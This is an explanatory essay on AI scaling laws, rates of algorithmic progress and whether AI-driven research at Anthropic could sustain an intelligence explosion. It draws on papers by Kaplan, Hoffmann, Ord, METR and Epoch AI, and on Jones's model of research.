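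Researchers fit a scaling law by training a series of models with the same method. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, so they try several combinations for each amount and keep the one with the lowest loss. Suppose the lowest loss is 4.00 with 10^18 operations, 3.57 with 10^19 and 3.18 with 10^20. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.05, so loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Researchers can extend the line to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

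Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found this exponent in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent is so small that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since x^0.05 = 2 gives x = 2^20.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters (adjustable weights) as its predecessor Gopher and learned from more than four times as much text. It took about the same compute to train and did better on a wide range of tests. They also fitted a new formula for the loss, L, of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

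L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, which no model can change. If developers split their compute optimally between N and D, the part of the loss above 1.69 is proportional to compute to the power −0.154, so halving that part takes about 90 times the compute. The formula puts Chinchilla's total loss at 1.94, so even an infinitely large model with infinite data would lower it by only 13 per cent.

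### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord asks how scaling can be so successful when it is so inefficient. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, compute must then grow as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Computer scientists usually regard polynomial growth rates like these as manageable, but the exponents they have in mind are rarely above 3. Ord notes that the 2022 results look even worse, since compute rises faster than any power law. This is because the loss can't fall below the fixed 1.69, so accuracy can never pass 1/1.69.

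Even so, the models improved greatly. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and users could easily see the difference each time. Ord remarks that in any other part of life, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He resolves the paradox by arguing that progress was impressive per year but poor per unit of compute. Companies could quadruple their compute every year because they started from a low level, and a large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before. Financial returns may also grow much faster than accuracy, in which case the returns from each model could fund a larger successor until electricity, chips or data ran out.

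Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers have halved the error once by using a million times as much compute. He said they could halve it again with another millionfold increase, but a third halving would probably be "game over".

These figures depend heavily on how Ord measures accuracy. In his example, the loss falls from 6 to 3. A loss of 6 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 0.25 per cent, and a loss of 3 means 5 per cent. The probability rises twentyfold, while accuracy in Ord's sense only doubles. By the same law, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by just 19 per cent, yet a step of this size separated GPT-2 from GPT-3. Ord is right that reducing loss takes a great deal of compute, but a small reduction may bring a large gain in ability.

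### Why prediction error is not intelligence

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that loss is still the best guide to underlying progress. In his view, the many techniques for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on text from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

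The slow period is harder to reconcile with Pachocki's view. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, though it came nearly three years later and could do far more. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after the prediction stage and to the shift to models that reason before they answer. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

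Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has become cautious about loss as a measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not register the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of the figures from his article, including each model's score on a capability index called AECI:

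| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Another weakness of loss as a measure of intelligence is that a scaling law can forecast the next model's loss quite precisely and still give little idea of what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky raised this problem in response to Pachocki's graph, remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

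### The ECI and training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, comes closer to measuring ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares models in Epoch AI's data and finds that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). That is about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase. The paper calls the relation close to log-linear across many orders of magnitude of compute, which means that multiplying compute by the same factor adds roughly the same number of points each time.

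The compute needed therefore grows exponentially with ECI. If a model at 130 takes one unit of compute, a model at 145 takes 10 and a model at 160 takes 100. In terms of S = e^ECI, the same relation is C = S^(1/6.5), which is polynomial with an exponent k of about 0.15. Doubling S then takes only 11 per cent more compute, but k depends on the size of an ECI point, which is arbitrary. On the original scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where one unit equals about 24 ECI points, the same slope gives a k of about 3.7.

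The slope of 6.5 probably overstates the effect of compute alone. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so some of the improvement measured across all models comes from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* shows that accuracy rises with compute, but also that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 do better than older ones trained with the same amount.

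*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this by comparing only models with the same algorithms and data. It found enough such models in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e. On the ECI, that is about 4 points, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. The individual families ranged from about 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase.

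The difference in slope affects the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts this threshold at 15 per cent more research output per ECI point, assuming a slope of 6.5. At a slope of 4, it would be about 25 per cent if the paper's other assumptions stayed the same. But twelve LLaMA models are a small sample, and none of them was a reasoning model. There is also too little recent data to tell whether the line bends at the largest scales, so the paper asks AI companies for estimates from models trained after 2024.

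### The time horizon and training compute

The same LLaMA models allow a rough estimate for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted this relation between the horizon, H, and its capability score, A:

H = e^(3.69A − 4.58)

If A rises by 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e, then the time horizon H grows as compute to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). Ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. If we use the slopes of the separate families instead, ten times the compute makes the horizon between 2.8 and 5.5 times as long.

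The comparison across all models again gives a higher exponent, about 0.9. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the horizon doubles three times, making it eight times longer.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) took a third approach in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, based on the steady exponential growth of both the time horizon and training compute between 2019 and 2025. Two quantities that both grow exponentially are related by a power law. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which gives an exponent of about 0.8.

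This figure also includes the effect of better algorithms, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress itself comes from spending on compute. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They applied this model to OpenAI's projections of its compute and found that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Their assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their result can't be evidence against one.

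All three estimates imply that training compute grows polynomially with time horizon, with an exponent k between about 1.1 and 1.6. A model with a time horizon ten times as long would need 13 to 41 times the training compute. These exponents are much smaller than Ord's 20, although his figure and these estimates describe language models trained in much the same way.

Running costs could still make long tasks uneconomical. In a post included in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Listen to the posts*, Ord asks whether the cost of reaching each time horizon grows faster than the horizon itself. If so, the most advanced systems would become less competitive with people as they took on longer tasks. Suppose a one-hour task costs $5 in compute or $50 in wages, and each doubling of its length triples the compute cost. The AI would be ten times cheaper for the one-hour task, but a 64-hour task would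 cost $3,645 in compute and $3,200 in wages.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to work through problems in many steps, and it could reason for longer before answering if given more inference compute.

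Epoch AI notes that o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on difficult science and mathematics questions without much more training compute. In the table above, the two models have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. At 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that gain would otherwise have taken about ten times as much, although o1 also needs more compute for each answer. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to reinforcement learning giving better returns at the time, and partly to the difficulty of quickly expanding reinforcement learning to the scale of GPT-4.5's training.

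Further gains may need much more computing power. OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One showed the effect of more training and the other the effect of longer reasoning. In both, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. As Ord explains in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, this means compute had to grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily.

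In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times the compute to achieve the gain that longer reasoning achieves with 100 times. To match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, it would need about a million times. Part of the reason may be that models write longer answers as reinforcement learning goes on. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would double the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, but by Ord's estimate, matching pretraining takes three times as many. He had to rely on a few published graphs, and developers have released little since. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still described scaling laws for reinforcement learning as largely unpublished.

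*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of reinforcement learning scaling, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of compute, and finally levels off. Some changes to the training method raised the final level, while others only reduced the compute needed to reach it. Some levelling off is inevitable because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, but more compute won't fix a method that levels off well below that.

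Longer reasoning has similar limits. In December 2024 the organisation ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on its visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7 per cent of them at one setting and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times the compute, a gain of about five percentage points per tenfold increase. The extra compute roughly halved the share it failed. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person would probably solve one of the puzzles for less than $5.

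Developers can partly replace training compute with inference compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson to estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, matching it takes roughly 10 to 90 times as much inference compute. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

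Whether more training or longer reasoning is cheaper depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on running the finished model. Ten times the training compute would add $9 billion. The same improvement from longer reasoning would add between about $9 billion and $89 billion if every answer needed it. Longer reasoning is much cheaper when only a few difficult questions need it. This may be the case for an AI that does research, because one valuable discovery could justify a very expensive answer.

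### Comparison with other fields

Other fields besides language modelling also need steeply rising amounts of computing power to improve. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines the history of chess and Go programs, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that steady improvement in these fields took exponentially more computing power, whereas economists usually assume that output follows a power of the inputs. Differences in computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in each field.

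For chess and Go, this finding depends on using Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. If the same programs were measured by playing strength, the computing power needed would grow polynomially, as in Felten's chess example. Weather forecasting has more natural units, but forecasts can't keep improving steadily for ever because none can be better than perfect. Computing power and methods also improved over the same decades, so it is difficult to separate their effects in historical data. The study is therefore good evidence that progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power, but weaker evidence about how much computing power each improvement would have needed with the methods held fixed.

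In the table below, k is the exponent in a polynomial cost curve. The ranges for the ECI and the time horizon run from the LLaMA estimates to the estimates from comparing all models.

| Measure | Relation to compute | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/loss, 2020 law | Grows as compute to the power 0.05 | Polynomial, k = 20 |
| 1/loss, 2022 law | Approaches a ceiling of 1/1.69 | Steeper than any polynomial near the ceiling |
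| 1/(loss − 1.69), 2022 law | Grows as compute to the power 0.154 | Polynomial, k ≈ 6.5 |
| ECI | 9 to 15 points per tenfold increase | Exponential |
| e^ECI | Grows as compute to the power 4 to 6.5 | Polynomial, k ≈ 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Time horizon | Grows as compute to the power 0.6 to 0.9 | Polynomial, k ≈ 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Accuracy from reinforcement learning | S-shaped curve | Exponential in the middle, then a ceiling |
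| Accuracy from longer reasoning | Roughly equal gains per tenfold increase | Exponential, with a ceiling at 100 per cent |
| Elo rating in chess and Go | Roughly equal gains per tenfold increase | Exponential in Elo, polynomial in playing strength |

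## How fast do better algorithms reduce the computing power needed?

Scaling laws show how much more compute a better model needs if developers keep the same methods. But methods also improve, so the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Researchers estimate how fast it falls by comparing how much compute models from different years took to reach the same performance. For example, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by 2026 developers could match the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with about one seven-hundredth of the training compute. Algorithmic efficiency at this level of performance therefore rose about 2.5-fold a year.

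No older model performs as well as the newest ones, so researchers use a scaling law to calculate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match them. If a new model used three times its predecessor's compute, but the old methods would have needed twelve times the predecessor's compute, researchers attribute the remaining factor of four to better algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The method's weakness is that the remainder also includes everything else, such as better training data and any error in the estimate of how much compute a model used.

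### Uniform savings and flatter cost curves

The two cases below start from a curve on which each level of intelligence needs ten times the physical compute of the last. In the first, a uniform improvement cuts the compute needed for every level to a tenth. In the second, the curve becomes flatter, so each further level needs five times the compute of the last instead of ten.

| Level | Old method, 10^I | Uniform improvement, 10^I/10 | Flatter curve, 5^I |
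|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 625 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 390,625 |

The uniform improvement adds one level however much compute a developer has, and the next level still requires ten times as much compute. The flatter curve adds 1.7 levels for a developer with 10,000 units of compute and 3.4 levels for one with 100 million.

The flatter curve reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 4 at level 2 and 256 at level 8, so no single number describes it the way ten describes the uniform improvement. A researcher who tested the flatter-curve method only on small models would badly underestimate it. If the method also multiplied all computing requirements by 20, it would need five times as much computing power as the old method at level 2, but still almost 13 times less at level 8.

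Researchers call an algorithmic improvement scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Effective compute works well as a measure only for improvements whose benefit is the same at every scale.

### Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient each year, which other writers usually round to three. The 95 per cent interval is 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

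Other estimates cover the whole process of making a model, including training after pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of about twofold to 37-fold. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Ho estimated tenfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) falls between them. On its capability scale, better software added 0.30 units a year and more compute added 0.27, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With fixed algorithms, the LLaMA models gained 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e. Matching the software gain with compute alone would therefore take about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.30/0.168)).

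In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of running models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They found that the price fell 3.2-fold a year for models whose weights anyone can download, after adjusting for better hardware, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
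|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 | 27 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Whole training process | 3.5 | 43 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Reaching a given capability score | 6 | 216 |
| Ho (2026) | Whole training process | 10 | 1,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2 | 33 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss, so an estimate of pretraining progress would miss that improvement. An estimate that covers the whole training process would include it, and should be higher for years in which reinforcement learning improved quickly.

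The evidence since 2024 is also poor, because companies rarely disclose how much compute their models took. Overestimating that compute makes us underestimate algorithmic progress by the same factor. Suppose a new model does as well as the old methods would have with 30 times last year's compute. If developers used five times last year's compute, algorithms improved sixfold, but if they used only three times as much, algorithms improved tenfold.

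Prices are also a poor guide unless researchers adjust them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the price users pay for a fixed capability falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Better hardware explains only about 1.3-fold a year. Some of the rest comes from companies' pricing decisions, and some from training small models for longer than usual. This longer training uses ten to a hundred times more compute but makes the model about ten times cheaper to run, so part of the cost moves from running the model to training it. Altman's figure of a 150-fold fall in the price of model output combines all these effects with real gains in efficiency.

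*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines Gundlach's figure for running costs with three estimates of training efficiency to arrive at an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. A tenfold gain would take almost six years at the low end of that range and a little over one year at the high end.

### Improvements that work better at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested whether algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier amounts of compute. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. Only a factor of about 2.6, equivalent to 9 per cent a year,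 was the same at every scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises their result as progress of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 58-fold for small models and 9,500-fold at the frontier. A university laboratory and a leading company could therefore use the same published methods and reach very different conclusions about how much those methods had improved.

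A later experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), also found slow progress among small models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of design and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better designs and training methods made training 3.7 times as efficient over the six years, while better data made it 12 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year, but only about 1.24-fold a year from better designs and training methods.

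An AI that improves itself by filtering its training text may soon run out of bad text to remove. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that filtering will be a one-time boost, but that AI could keep helping to create new tasks for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's experiment can't show what the balance is at the frontier, where training runs are about a million times larger or more.

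### What happens if compute stops growing

Scale dependence is a problem for a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves while physical compute stays fixed. If past algorithms became so valuable only because compute kept growing, past progress overstates what an AI could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which the benefit of better algorithms depends on the available compute. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual formula for effective compute is A × T. In the extreme case, it is min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no further benefit unless training compute also grows.

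Suppose A and T are both 100, so effective compute is 10,000. If researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, effective compute stays at 10,000. If T later rises to 1,000 as well, effective compute rises to 1,000,000. Dividing effective compute by T, as the usual formula does, would then suggest that algorithms had become ten times better, even though nobody had discovered anything new that year. An AI limited to 100 units of compute could never raise effective compute above 10,000, however much it improved its algorithms.

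The real relationship is surely less extreme, and past progress may have favored large scale partly because of what companies chose to look for. They expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with more of it. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of small training runs, though academic researchers sometimes do. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, but it is unknown whether enough of them exist.

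Tom Davidson, who works on models of intelligence explosions, thinks the correction for larger training runs is small for the figures that AI companies use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Part of that gain comes from the larger training run. To remove that part, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If matching this smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

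The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It is much larger for 2012 to 2023, when compute grew enormously, so Davidson's argument is a better defense of recent company figures than of the long historical estimates. Even in his example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. That could determine whether acceleration sustains itself if the returns to research are close to the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would resolve the question, since only they can run their newest methods at last year's scale.

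### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply in the same thread notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

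Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs advanced the frontier. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If he is right, Anthropic's experience may not be typical.

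These statements suggest that outside estimates of algorithmic progress could be too low, if outsiders overestimated the compute of the newest models by a larger factor than that of older ones and so thought compute was growing faster than it was. Overestimating every model by the same factor would not change the estimated growth rate. Anthropic has not published the compute of each model, so outsiders cannot check which happened.

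The totals also leave out experiments, which use most of the research compute at frontier companies. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are consistent if finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, had already examined whether progress at Anthropic was speeding up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no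 payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

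Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still report its main conclusions and say how far they depended on redacted evidence, but it also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

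The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

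The compute needed grows exponentially with such an index, so doubling the number of points gained per year requires squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow a hundredfold. If better algorithms used to supply a factor of three and physical compute kept growing as before, algorithms would now have to supply a factor of about 30, far above every estimate in the table. Algorithms may have improved that fast, or a point on the index may now take less compute to gain, for example because reinforcement learning suits the benchmarks particularly well.

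In a comment on METR's findings, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have each sped up once, when they began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, with Anthropic about a year behind. Nostalgebraist observes that the best ECI scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that this earlier change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled too.

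This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does, and it also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR's judgement deserves some extra weight because it saw evidence that outsiders did not. Later scores should help to separate the two explanations. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic's rate of progress roughly constant at its new level, while growing help from AI should raise it further.

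### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research and not from more compute or other inputs.

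In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

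At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it is weaker evidence that a doubling has already happened than METR's estimate is.

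### Why faster progress may not sustain itself

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising while human labour and physical compute stay fixed. Both have been growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for coding grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. METR found that training compute did not grow faster than before, but even steady growth in compute may be necessary to keep progress going.

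AI tools could speed up algorithmic progress once without making it keep accelerating. Suppose new tools double every researcher's output, and progress becomes twice as fast. If the next tools add nothing further, progress will slow again as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that research output rises by 9 per cent per ECI point, below the 15 per cent needed. It gets this figure by averaging the reported fourfold rise in productivity over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. An average can hide a recent change, and if the whole rise had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. But the fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff and is probably too high. According to the paper, the true value is probably rising, so a result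 below the threshold in September 2026 is weak evidence about 2027.

Even if acceleration briefly sustains itself, it may not last. Suppose half of a model's training compute goes to processes that AI is good at improving and half to processes it can't yet improve. If AI makes the first half ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement to the same half lowers the total only to 50.5. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other half. Some improvements also have limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, according to Lorica, found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

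## Does each improvement in AI yield enough research to produce the next?

If the algorithms that run AI researchers become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But further improvements are harder to find, because earlier researchers have already made the easiest ones. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each further doubling of efficiency. Economists have a standard model for comparing these two growth rates.

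### Jones's model of research

Charles Jones (1995) introduced the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. When economists apply it to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β are those of the efficiency model by Davidson and colleagues: λ allows for duplicated work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

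growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves every time efficiency quadruples. With any β above zero, the growth rate keeps falling in this way. Jones argued that economies kept growing anyway because their populations grew and supplied more researchers. If the number of researchers grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice for every doubling of cumulative research effort.

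If AI does all the research, nobody has to hire the extra researchers. Let H be the physical compute that runs them, and suppose each AI does research as well as a person. In suitable units, the number of AI researchers is then H times A. Substituting H·A for L gives:

growth rate of A = δ·H^λ·A^(λ−β)

With H fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made the same substitution in 1985 in a model where AI speeds up the improvement of hardware.

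The table shows three doublings of efficiency for two values of r. It assumes that researchers don't duplicate work (λ = 1), that the first doubling takes six months and that the workforce stays the same size during each doubling. One unit of research is the amount the original workforce does in a month.

| Doubling | Workforce | Research needed, r = 0.8 | Months, r = 0.8 | Research needed, r = 1.2 | Months, r = 1.2 |
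|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Third | 4 | 33.9 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 4.8 |

Ideas get harder to find whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. At 0.8, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as the last, which is more than a doubled workforce can do in the same time. At 1.2, each takes only 1.8 times as much, so each doubling is faster than the last. The difference is small at first, but the tenth doubling takes more than two years at 0.8 and about two months at 1.2. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the infinite series of doublings would end after about four and a half years.

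Duplicated work does not change the threshold, but it makes doubling times change more slowly for a given r. With λ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, the third doubling would take 5.3 months instead of 4.8.

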